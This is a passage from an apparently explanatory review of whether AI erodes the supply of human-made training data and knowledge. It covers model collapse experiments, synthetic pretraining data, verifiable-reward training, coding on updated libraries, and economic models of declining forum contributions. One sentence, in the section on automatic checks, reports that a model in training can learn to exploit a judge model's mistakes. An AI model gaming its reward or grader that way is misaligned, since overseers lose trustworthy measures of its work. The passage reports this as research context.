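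Rising spending doesn't necessarily mean more judgements. An hour of a cardiologist's time costs many times as much as an hour of simple clicking, so a company could spend more and receive fewer ratings. This is roughly what one would expect if models took over the easy comparisons and automatic checks took over tasks such as coding, where a program can test the answer. People would then be left with the cases that neither can settle.

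People also still decide which chatbot ranks highest on the Arena leaderboard, a prominent scoreboard where visitors compare answers from two models and vote. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the top four companies' scores in March 2026 as 1,503, 1,495, 1,494 and 1,481, on a scale like the one used for chess players. With a 22-point lead, the first company's model should win about 53% of votes against the fourth's. Distinguishing 53% from an even contest takes roughly 1,000 votes between the two models. Ranking models by votes therefore requires more human judgements as their scores get closer.

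Harder tests require people with rarer expertise. *GPQA* (Rein and colleagues, 2023) is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that the answers would be hard to look up. Other specialists in the same field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, even though they had full access to the web and usually spent more than half an hour on each question. On questions like these, a developer can't replace a missing chemist with more general raters.

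Specialists also make mistakes, which other specialists then have to find. Nearly 1,000 contributors helped write Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions released in 2025. The research organisation FutureHouse later checked the exam's chemistry and biology questions, using an AI tool to search published research and asking experts to examine a sample. It estimated that published evidence conflicted with about 29% of the official answers to those questions. FutureHouse pointed out that the exam's reviewers had not been required to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes.

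That check needed both the AI tool, which made it practical, and the experts, who made it credible. Tests may also not stay useful for long. Stanford HAI finds that models now master within months tests that were meant to challenge them for years. Each replacement test needs new questions and people who can tell whether the answers are right.

Developers can recruit more of those people by paying for them, up to a point. A company that hires a named specialist on a contract can check her qualifications, ask about her reasoning and drop her if her work is poor, none of which is easy with an anonymous worker on Mechanical Turk. But she probably has the same chatbots at hand as everyone else, and she too earns more if she finishes sooner. A developer who wants proof that her opinion is independent may have to pay extra, for instance to have her work on a supervised computer or explain her answer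 in a live call.

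## Training experiments with less human data

To test whether a shortage of human-made data would harm AI models, researchers can train models with less of it. The results vary widely. In one experiment, a language model given a passage about medieval church towers ended up listing jackrabbits. In another, models learned faster when a third of their training text was machine-written. The results depend mostly on whether the researchers replaced human text with synthetic data or kept the human text and added synthetic data, and on how they produced the synthetic data.

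### Models trained on earlier models' output

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration of model collapse. The researchers trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, further on Wikipedia articles. They then had it write a continuation of every 64-token passage in the training set, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process for nine generations.

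The team measured each model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. OPT-125m's perplexity fell from 115 to 34 after extra training on the human-written articles. Models trained only on the previous model's output did 20 to 28 points worse. When the team kept a random 10% of the original articles in every round, performance worsened only slightly.

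Shumailov and colleagues distinguish an early stage of collapse, in which models lose rare material, from a late stage, in which the output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data. Chance alone can remove rare material. Suppose one page in 1,000 mentions a particular fault, and a model that has learned this exact frequency writes 1,000 pages to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of the new pages mentions the fault ($0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$), in which case a successor trained only on those pages can't learn about it.

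The experiment probably exaggerates the speed of the loss, because the team generated text with beam search, a method that looks for the most probable continuation and so rarely produces anything unusual.

### A bell curve that narrows

The same process is easier to follow with a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes quantities such as people's heights. Suppose someone measures 100 people and fits the curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the measurements most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. It comes out slightly too small on average, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one:

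$$E[\hat{\sigma}^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{100}\right)\sigma^2 = 0.99\,\sigma^2$$

If we then draw 100 invented heights from the fitted curve, fit a new curve to those, and repeat, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each round. After 100 rounds it is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ of the original, and very tall and very short people have mostly disappeared from the data.

A typical run loses more variance than the average above. After 100 rounds, the median variance is about 13% of the original. The average is higher because a few runs have a large variance. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance eventually falls to zero even with the formula that corrects the 1% bias.

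In the example, the expected variance falls by only about 1% over 100 rounds if each round uses 10,000 samples instead of 100. If each round still uses 100 samples but 10 of them are new measurements of real people, the expected variance settles at about 95% of the original. The second result agrees with the finding that keeping 10% of the Wikipedia articles prevented most of the damage. But a bell curve has only two numbers to learn, so ten real heights do a lot to correct its variance. A language model has to learn many separate facts, and adding ten real web pages doesn't restore a fact that none of them mentions.

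### Adding synthetic data to human data

When an AI company trains a new model, it doesn't have to throw away its old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each round with adding to it. Their mathematical analysis uses linear regression, in which a model learns $d$ weights from $T$ examples that contain random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Each fitted model then labels another batch of $T$ examples, with new noise, for the next model. After $n$ rounds, counting the original fit as the first, the expected errors are:

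$$\text{Replace: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \times n \qquad\qquad \text{Add: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

The error grows without limit if each batch replaces the last. If the batches accumulate, the batch added in round $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the data, so its noise moves the model by $1/i$ as much and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. The sum in brackets therefore never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, about 1.64.

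Statisticians already knew that the error doubles in the second round of the "replace" formula. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) credits Awan and Cai with showing in 2020 that an estimate made from one round of synthetic data has twice the variance of one made from the real data.

A bounded error can still be much larger than it would have been with more human data. The table gives the error relative to the first model's. The last column gives the error under the same assumptions if people label every batch.

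| Round | Replace | Add synthetic data | Add human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

By round 100, the model with synthetic additions is only slightly worse than the first model, but its error is about 160 times what it would have been if humans had labeled the data in every round. In this simple setting, keeping the existing human-made data prevents collapse but doesn't make up for the loss of new human data.

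Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. The table shows the models' test loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, stories added | Round 4, stories replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
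| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Models in the "added" column improved slightly, but they also had more text to train on. To check whether the extra text explained the difference, the team trained the smallest model on an equally large set of purely synthetic stories, and its loss still rose to 2.18. Loss also depended heavily on how the model generated text. When the team made the smallest model favour its most likely words, its loss after ten rounds of replacement reached 9.85, compared with 2.91 under the usual setting.

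This is good evidence that replacing data and adding to it have different effects, but weaker evidence about human text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data in the experiment is synthetic, and kindergarten-level stories contain few rare facts for a model to lose. In a separate test with photographs of faces, adding synthetic images slowed the decline but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses.

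### Does a small share of synthetic data do harm?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much gloomier conclusion, also from linear regression. They assume that a fixed share $p$ of the training examples is synthetic and that its underlying pattern differs from the real one by an amount $c^2$. When there are many more examples $n$ than weights $d$, the error is approximately:

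$$\text{Error} \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2$$

Collecting more data in the same proportions shrinks the first term but not the second, so at some point the error stops falling. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse and write that a synthetic share as small as 1% can cause it. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites the same result with a figure of 0.1%. The formula has no threshold, so both figures are only illustrations.

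With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $d = 100$ and $c^2 = 1$, the floor is 0.01 if 10% of the data is synthetic, and it equals the ordinary error at 10,000 examples. If 1% is synthetic, the floor is 0.0001, and the two are equal only at a million examples. If the synthetic share were 24%, as Visokay and colleagues estimated for crawlable web pages, the floor would be about 6% of the mismatch. "Collapse" here means that extra data stops helping, not that the model writes nonsense.

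The two linear-regression results are compatible because they answer different questions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error keeps growing from one model to the next, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether one model trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data does as well as it would on the same amount of real data. Dohmatob and colleagues also assume that the mismatch between real and synthetic data stays the same size however much data there is. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' analysis, the mistakes in synthetic data come from random noise, so they shrink as batches get larger.

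A constant mismatch is realistic for some errors. If a model always recommends a setting that an update removed, a million more of its answers will repeat the mistake. A constant mismatch is less realistic when someone checks the text and discards bad examples, because this reduces the mismatch.

Dohmatob and colleagues also tested language models of 124 to 204 million parameters on simple stories. The original stories were again machine-written. Even moderate amounts of synthetic text made the models improve more slowly with further training. When trained on synthetic stories alone, the larger models did better at first but fell behind the smallest beyond about 30 billion tokens, apparently because a larger model can copy the flaws in its training data more closely.

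### One name for several failures

Some of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of the term. Under some definitions, a model has collapsed if its error rises at all. Others require the error to grow without limit, the output to lose all variety, rare material to disappear, or additional data to become less useful.

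In one experiment with generated faces, the models' error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it described this as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same chart that the models had avoided collapse. Both conclusions are correct because the two groups defined collapse differently.

Schaeffer and colleagues also question how Shumailov and colleagues interpret their own proof about normal distributions. The variance shrinks to zero, but the distance from the original distribution grows because the fitted mean drifts away from the true mean. Someone who reads only the definitions at the start of Shumailov and colleagues' paper could easily think lost variety caused both.

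The researchers forecast that synthetic text on the web won't make future models useless, because old data remains available and developers keep getting better at filtering. They expect models to lose some rare material, but can't say how much or how quickly. This seems right, but two of the researchers also worked on the study that found accumulation safe, and other researchers remain more worried. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still states that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse.

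Schaeffer and colleagues add that the leading laboratories have already stored plenty of text written before chatbots, though that text can't cover anything people learned later.

In *Future of AI Models*, Satharasi and Iyengar (2025) tried to predict when collapse will happen by measuring how similar English Wikipedia articles from the same year were to one another, for each year from 2013 to 2025. Similarity began rising before the public had language models, so AI can't explain the whole trend. They trained no models on the articles, so their results don't show how similar articles can be before a model trained on them collapses.

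### Mixing human and synthetic text in pretraining

The largest controlled study of synthetic text in pretraining used much more realistic data. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web pages with two kinds of synthetic text. One kind was real web pages that a model had rephrased, either in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. The other was new textbook chapters that the model wrote from keywords or outlines based on web pages. Each model's training data contained 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% synthetic text.

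Models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web pages reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web pages alone, at least with larger amounts of data. Models trained only on rephrased text were no faster than those trained only on web pages, and models trained only on textbook chapters did notably worse. Models trained on one-third textbook chapters and two-thirds web pages began to beat those trained only on web pages after about 20 billion tokens, but models trained on two-thirds textbook chapters did not.

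These results are good news for developers, with some qualifications. The web pages were unfiltered, so rephrasing may have helped partly by cleaning up messy text, which a good filter could also do. Kang and colleagues measured loss on English text that excluded code and mathematics, so the results provide little evidence about programming. They also studied a single round of training on synthetic text and did not test training later models on the output of earlier ones.

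Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used carefully filtered web pages as a tougher baseline. Most of their models had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 21 billion tokens, half original web text and half rephrased. They averaged scores across 12 benchmarks.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| High-quality FineWeb pages | 11.8 |
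| DCLM, the best web collection tested | 13.8 |
| FineWeb pages, half rephrased as tutorials | 14.3 |
| FineWeb pages, half rephrased as tables | 14.8 |
| FineWeb pages, half rephrased as mathematics problems | 15.3 |

The type of rephrasing mattered most. Of eight older methods, only one clearly beat DCLM. Turning pages into textbook-like passages produced a score of 11.8, no better than the original pages. Some of the gain from question-like formats could come from practice for the tests, which also consist of questions.

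The rephrasing model didn't have to be very capable. A version of Google's Gemma with 1 billion parameters produced better training text than one with 27 billion, and Kang and colleagues found little benefit from models larger than about 8 billion parameters. This makes sense if most of the information comes from the human-written page and the model only changes its form. Rephrasing therefore gets more out of existing human text, but it can't supply a fix that nobody has written down.

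The best share of synthetic text also depends on what a developer would otherwise use, and studies disagree on how it changes with model size. Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated high shares less well. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found the opposite, with a best share of about 12.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 25% for a 6-billion-parameter one. But 25% was the highest share it tested for the larger model, so the best share could be higher.

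Synthetic text replaced fresh web pages in the first study, but in *Continually self-improving AI* it partly replaced repeated training on the same pages, which helps less each time. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) found both patterns in very small language models. With 90% synthetic text, models of 51 million parameters generally lost more performance than those of 16 million. But when the amount of real text was fixed, training first on good synthetic text improved the results, and more of it helped more.

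If human text becomes scarce, adding good synthetic text is probably better than adding nothing, and often better than repeating the same human text. On this evidence, a shortage that affected every kind of text equally would be manageable. But these studies don't show what would happen if one particular kind disappeared, such as answers about new software.

### Learning from automatic checks

A model can also improve without more human text if a program can tell whether it has succeeded. This is called training with a verifiable reward. It works roughly as follows:

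1. The developer collects problems with a known answer or an automatic test.
2. The model attempts each problem several times.
3. A program checks every attempt and gives it a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The developer adjusts the model to make the successful attempts more likely.

DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese company, documented this method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It scored each attempt relative to the others on the same problem:

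$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then strengthens whatever the model did in the four successes. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem or rate its reasoning.

DeepSeek first applied this to a pretrained model and gave it no worked examples at this stage. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Every answer in that competition is a whole number, so the answers are easy to check.

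People still contributed a great deal to this result, writing problems and much of the text from which the model had learned language and basic mathematics. That earlier training is essential, because if all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. The first version mixed languages and was hard to read. For the final model, DeepSeek added thousands of worked examples at the start, and later about 200,000 examples of tasks such as writing and factual questions. It also used preference data to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

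No program can check whether a letter declining a job offer is tactful, or whether a summary of a court ruling leaves out the point that matters to a tenant. A developer can have another model judge such work against criteria that people write. But DeepSeek avoided using models as judges for its reasoning tasks, because a model in training can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

Even in programming, an automatic check catches only the errors its tests cover. The spreadsheet software that turns 3 April into 4 March after an update would pass any test that uses only 5 May, because swapping the day and month leaves that date unchanged. Someone has to notice that the two can be swapped before they can write a test that catches it, and they might learn this from a stranger's complaint on a forum.

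### Software released after training

The most relevant question about the loss of forums is whether a model can work with new software using its documentation and source code, without threads in which people work through problems. Researchers have tested parts of this with libraries, packages of ready-made code that other programs use. A new version of a library may rename a function or change what it does, and a model trained on older code may keep writing code for the old version.

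In *RustEvo²*, Liang, Gong and colleagues (2025) built coding tasks from 588 changes to libraries for the programming language Rust. Models solved 56.1% of tasks involving changes from before their training data ended, but only 32.5% of those involving later changes. Giving the models relevant documentation improved their success on the later changes by 13.5% on average, which is still well short of 56.1% whether the gain is relative or in percentage points.

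The type of change also mattered. Models solved 65.8% of tasks with functions that had newly become a stable part of the language, and 38.0% of tasks where a function kept its name and inputs but behaved differently. The date fault is of the second type. The code looks correct and runs without an error, so the model has no sign that it should check the documentation.

Documentation helped even less in an earlier test, *CodeUpdateArena*. Liu, Pandit and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent updates to 54 functions in seven Python libraries and wrote 670 tasks that required the updated versions. Because the updates were fictional, no model could have seen them in training. The open models tested could not use the changes reliably, even with the documentation placed before the task. Those models were much weaker than current ones, and an invented update may conflict more sharply with what a model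 has learned than a real one does.

Documentation helped far more in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (2025), in which Chen and colleagues tested models on four less common Python libraries with a total of 1,017 functions. Access to the documentation raised the models' performance by 83% to 220%. Most of the benefit came from the code examples rather than the written descriptions or the lists of inputs.

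A good answer on Stack Overflow often consists mainly of such an example. Maintainers can write examples too, and a model can generate them and run them to see which work. These examples may replace much of what forums provided for a new library, if somebody writes them or the model has a working copy of the library to experiment with.

In all three tests, models wrote code without the tools that programmers' AI agents now use. A current agent can install the new version, read its source code, run a first attempt and correct it after an error message. It should do much better on renamed functions, because using the old name immediately causes an error. A change in behaviour is still harder to handle, because the agent needs some reason to think the output is wrong.

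Researchers could measure the effect of losing forums by giving an agent the same tasks twice, once with only the documentation and source code for a new software version and once with forum threads about that version as well. If the threads made no difference, a model would lose little when programmers stopped writing them. The threads would probably help most with faults that depend on something the agent can't read or run, such as a bank's private server that rejects a payment only when the customer's name contains an accent.

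## Mathematical models of when contributions collapse

When people ask a chatbot some of the questions they would have posted on a forum, the forum may lose more than those questions, because answerers have less reason to visit a quiet forum and people have less reason to ask when fewer people answer. Mathematical models can show when this further loss stays small and when it continues until almost nobody posts.

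### A small model of a forum

Suppose people have 100 questions a month that they would post on a forum if they were sure of an answer. AI takes a share $s$ of these. People post the rest in proportion to the chance of an answer, $a$, which depends on how busy the forum was the month before:

$$Q_t = 100(1-s)\,a_t, \qquad a_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } Q_{t-1} \ge 50 \\ Q_{t-1}/50 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

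If AI takes 40% of the questions, the forum drops from 100 questions a month to 60 and stays there, because 60 is enough to keep the answerers. If AI takes 60%, the forum drops to 40, which is too few to keep them. The chance of an answer falls to 80%, so people post 32 questions the next month, then 25.6, and so on towards zero.

These numbers are only illustrative. The threshold is a 50% share because the forum needs 50 of its 100 possible questions to keep its answerers. If it needed only 20, AI could take up to 80% of the questions before the forum began to empty. Guaranteeing a minimum chance of an answer also changes the outcome. If the owner paid a few people to keep that chance at 50% or higher, the forum that loses 60% of its questions to AI would settle at 20 questions a month.

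The decline is reversible in this version. Below 50 questions, each month's total is $2(1-s)$ times the previous month's, so if AI's share dropped back to 40%, even a nearly empty forum would grow by 20% a month until it recovered to 60. But this recovery depends on the assumption that the chance of an answer falls in proportion to the number of questions. If it fell with the square of that number, a forum with 40 questions would keep shrinking toward zero even at the 40% share, to 38.4 the next month and then 35.4. Only a forum with more than about 42 questions would recover.

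Stack Overflow's early figures are roughly consistent with a falling chance that a question gets answered. In the five months after ChatGPT's release, the share of questions that received an answer fell from about 63% to 57%. But the questions also seem to have become harder, which would leave more of them unanswered even if nobody who answers questions had left.

### When people learn less for themselves

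Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, find a similar trap in what a whole community knows. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular situation, such as one patient's symptoms. A good decision requires both. When a programmer works out why her own system fails, she may also add a little to general knowledge by writing up the fix. But she makes the effort only to fix her own system, so if AI gives her good advice about it, she makes less effort and the community learns less.

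General knowledge also goes out of date. Let $X$ be the accuracy of general knowledge, $e$ each person's effort, $I$ the number of people who pool what they learn, and $\lambda$ the amount that a unit of effort adds. Then:

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + \lambda I e_t} + \Sigma^2$$

The last term, $\Sigma^2$, measures how much the world changes from one period to the next. It reduces $X$ unless people make enough effort to keep up.

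As general knowledge shrinks, effort becomes less useful and people make less effort. Whether knowledge falls to zero depends on the elasticity of effort, $\varepsilon$, the percentage by which effort falls when its payoff falls by 1%. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a small stock of knowledge shrinks to nothing only if $\varepsilon$ is above 4. When the stock of knowledge, $X$, is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to $X^2$, while the effort people choose is proportional to $X^{\varepsilon/2}$. Suppose knowledge halves, so that maintaining it takes a quarter as much effort. With an elasticity of 2, people halve their effort, which is more than enough, and knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they cut their effort to an eighth, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

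Above an elasticity of 4, sufficiently accurate AI advice makes general knowledge collapse however much the community knew at the start, and the long-run stock of knowledge can drop suddenly when AI passes that level of accuracy. Below 4, better AI advice still reduces general knowledge, but gradually. In both cases, people are best off in the long run if AI's accuracy is limited, so Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator that adds errors to AI advice. If knowledge is already low, the regulator first blocks the advice completely until knowledge recovers, then allows it up to a cap on accuracy. Unlike more accurate AI advice, better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

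An elasticity above 4 is very high, since a 10% fall in the payoff would cut effort by about a third. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured this elasticity, that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge, and that the proposed remedy is politically infeasible. The missing measurement is a serious problem because the elasticity determines whether the trap exists. The objection about AI producing general knowledge applies only to the main version of the model. In an extension where AI adds some general knowledge every period, the community ends up with little knowledge instead of none.

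The critical value also depends on how much public contributions fall when private effort falls. It rises from 4 to 8 if halving one's effort reduces one's contribution to general knowledge by only about 30%.

Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that everyone in the model is identical and that generations don't overlap. She argues that dropping these assumptions would change the stability results. This seems relevant to forums, where a few people who enjoy answering may continue long after the average user has left.

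### Open-source maintainers without visitors

Some contributors depend directly on other people seeing their work. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models one such group, the maintainers of open-source packages. In "vibe coding", an AI agent chooses and combines packages for someone who may never read the documentation or report a fault. Maintainers then miss out on the reputation, consulting work and sales that come from direct contact with users. In the main version of the model, their reward is proportional to $1-v$, where $v$ is the share of users who rely on AI.

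AI also makes new packages easier to write by helping developers build on existing ones. The overall effect depends on who uses AI. The table shows results from the model's formulas, using the researchers' preferred parameters and assuming 70% of use goes through AI.

| Change from no AI use | Only developers use AI | Package users rely on AI too |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | +16% | −74% |
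| Packages shared | None | −70% |
| Average quality of shared packages | +5% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

When package users rely on AI too, maintainers lose 70% of their reward per user but save only about 12% on development. For as many projects to start as before, AI users would have to bring maintainers at least 84% as much reward as direct users do.

The developer of Tailwind CSS, a popular tool for styling web pages, reports a similar pattern. Koren and colleagues show that downloads of Tailwind kept rising while questions about it on Stack Overflow declined. The developer says visits to the documentation have fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. These figures are one company's account, and revenue fell by twice as much as visits, so the lost visits may not fully explain the lost revenue.

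The numbers in the model are much less certain. Koren and colleagues had no estimate of how easily people switch between packages, so they borrowed one from a study of video games. The 70% loss also depends on the assumption that maintainers earn nothing from people who use their packages through AI, but many maintainers have other support. A survey the researchers cite estimates that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open-source software, mostly through their employees' work, and an employer who needs a package fixed may pay for the work even if few people read the documentation. The model is good evidence that some projects need a new source of income, but not that AI will end open source in general.

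### Machine text in a shared archive

Contributions can also decline in quality while the archive keeps growing. Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, model an archive such as Wikipedia that both people and AI learn from and write for. They track its size, its quality, people's skill, AI's skill and the number of questions people ask AI. The size of the archive, $K$, changes as follows:

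$$\frac{dK}{dt} = \alpha_H H + \alpha_A\,Q\,g - \delta K$$

Here $H$ is human skill, $Q$ is the number of questions people ask AI, and $g$ is the share of AI text that moderators allow in. The coefficients $\alpha_H$ and $\alpha_A$ determine how much people and AI contribute, and $\delta$ is the rate at which material disappears or goes out of date.

In most of the simulations, moderators admit AI text of accuracy $a$ according to this formula:

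$$g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(a-a_0)}}$$

The threshold $a_0$ is the accuracy at which moderators admit half of the text. If AI text has an accuracy of 0.6, they admit 73% of it when $a_0$ is 0.5, but only 12% when $a_0$ is 0.8.

Nettasinghe and Zhao simulated nine combinations of assumptions. When people write most of the archive and learn mainly from it, modest AI use makes the archive and human skill grow faster than they would without AI, with a slight loss of quality. Raising the threshold to 0.8 here improves quality but leaves a smaller archive. The worst outcome comes when AI contributes far more readily than people do and people learn more from AI than from the archive. Human skill, AI skill and quality then fall together, while less skilled people ask AI more and more questions.

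The researchers conclude that stricter moderation can stop this collapse. But in the simulation supporting that conclusion, they also made people five times as productive as in the worst case and cut AI's contribution rate by 40%. Some of the improvement must come from those changes, so the comparison can't show how much moderation would achieve alone.

In another simulation, AI's skill keeps improving even as the archive gets worse, because developers learn much more from users' feedback.

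Nettasinghe and Zhao also fitted the size equation to English Wikipedia for 33 months on either side of ChatGPT's release. They did not measure AI text, but used the number of active editors to represent human skill and Wikipedia's page views to represent questions to AI. After the release, the AI coefficient rose from almost zero to 0.96, while the human one fell from 0.70 to 0.22. This shows that page views became a better predictor of the number of new pages and editor numbers became a worse one, but it doesn't show that AI replaced human editors.

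For a given number of active editors, the new human coefficient implies that people write 68% fewer pages. This drop is far larger than any effect on editing in the natural experiments on Wikipedia. Nettasinghe and Zhao call the fit a proof of concept, not a causal test.

A simpler model suggests that a gradual decline can easily be mistaken for a tipping point. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) links human ability, data quality and AI capability, and reports a critical level of dependence on AI beyond which the system degenerates. But for any level of dependence, the equations in its simulation are linear and have a single equilibrium, which is stable at every level above zero. More dependence lowers all three quantities smoothly, and the critical level on the chart is only the point where data quality changes most sharply.

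### AI that gets worse as more people use it

Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, assume that AI's output becomes less valuable as more people use it, because developers train new models on that output. In their model, people work in pairs. Each person can work by hand, use AI or do nothing. Work by hand costs $c_h$ and is worth $b/2$ to each partner. Using AI costs less, $c_a$, and is worth $a/2$ to each partner, where:

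$$a = b - m x$$

Here $x$ is the share of people who use AI, and $m$ is the strength of model collapse.

With the paper's example values ($b=4.5$, $c_h=2$, $c_a=1.5$ and $m=2$), everyone works by hand before AI arrives and gets a payoff of 2.5. The first person to use AI gets 3, because her AI work is still as good as human work and costs less. Others follow, AI gets worse, and people stop switching once half of them use it. The average payoff rises slightly at first, to about 2.53, but ends at 2.25, which leaves everyone worse off than before AI even though each person chose sensibly.

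Baumann and colleagues prove that AI leaves everyone worse off than before whenever some people still work by hand alongside AI users in the long run. The people who work by hand gain as much from their own work as they did before, but they lose overall because some of their partners now use AI and contribute worse work. AI users can't be doing any better than they are, or more people would switch to AI.

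Weaker model collapse can reverse the result. With $m=0.4$, everyone uses AI and the average payoff rises to 2.6. In the model, AI also makes people better off when it does useful work that nobody would otherwise do, such as transcribing meetings. But the harm can still spread if people who use AI for routine work start, out of habit, to use it for work they would have done better themselves.

The result depends heavily on $m$, which Baumann and colleagues assume rather than measure. At $m = 2$, AI work would lose 44% of its value if everyone used AI. In reality, a developer could keep offering its old model if the new one were worse. Training experiments also suggest that errors stay limited when developers keep the human data and add synthetic data to it.

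AI has so far improved as its use has spread. Koren and colleagues cite a test on real software faults in which Claude models solved 2% in 2024 and 74% by early 2026. Familiarity with the test may explain some of that rise, and better methods could be masking some damage from machine-written data. Still, there is no sign of a decline like the one in the example. The theorem convincingly shows what would happen under strong model collapse but gives no reason to expect it.

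### Paying people for training data

*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) argues that if people contribute less because AI takes the benefit of their work, giving each creator a strong right to charge AI companies would not be enough to solve the problem. A dominant AI company could offer less than the work is worth to society, and creators would then put less effort into it.

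In their model, the most original creators' incentives fall furthest below what would be best for society, a result they call the "originality penalty". The company prefers representative data, so it underpays most for work that differs from everyone else's. For example, a cook who spends months reconstructing a forgotten technique might lose most of her incentive, while one who writes up this year's popular recipes might lose only part of it.

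The problem can grow over time. When an AI model is good, people rely on it more in their creative work, so their work becomes more alike. The company then trains the model on this less varied work, and the model gets worse. Dai and colleagues call this the "curse of precision". It can happen even if the company keeps buying new work from people, whereas the models in the best-known experiments on model collapse were trained mostly or entirely on machine-written text.

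How often developers update an AI system may also matter. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, models systems that combine information from many people. Some ways of weighting the training data reliably improve what people learn across a wide range of situations if the system updates slowly enough, but none do if it updates too quickly. The paper also finds that specialised systems, trained on data about one topic or from nearby people, are safer than a single global one.

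Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that would negotiate with the AI company on behalf of all creators and pay each according to how much their work adds. In their mathematical model, this restores the right incentives if the intermediary has full information about the creators. On a programming forum, for instance, the intermediary would have to judge how much one person's warning about a database fault improved an AI model trained on millions of other posts. The researchers acknowledge that their proposal is a benchmark and not a finished policy.

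### Conditions for erosion

In most of these models, people gain by using AI and ignore how their reduced contributions hurt others. The models differ on what could limit the damage. The table lists five conditions that affect the outcome and the measurements needed to judge each one.

| Condition | Erosion is more likely if | What nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | AI can do most of what people used the site for | The share of possible questions that people take to AI |
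| Audience | Contributors need visitors | How much contributions fall when the audience shrinks by a given amount |
| Filtering | Machine text gets in unchecked | How much machine text moderators miss, and how much human work they give up to check the rest |
| Payment | Developers don't pay for new work | How much new human work a given payment produces |
| Need for human input | AI can't discover and check new facts itself | How much AI's quality falls as its use grows, and how much new knowledge it adds |

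The evidence is strongest for substitution. On Stack Overflow, questions fell most for popular programming languages, which AI handles well, while advice posts on Reddit and edits on Wikipedia show no comparable drop. But even a precise count of questions doesn't show how much of the fall came directly from people switching to AI. In December 2025, Stack Overflow received about 4% as many questions as in early 2023. In the small forum model, AI's share of such a fall depends on how many questions it takes to keep the answerers. If four a month were enough, AI could have taken 96% of questions while the remaining askers still got answers. If it takes 50, as in the original example, AI could have taken only 60%, and the loss of answerers would have caused the rest of the fall within eleven months. Paying people to answer would achieve little in the first case, but in the second it could bring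 the forum back to 40% of its original size.

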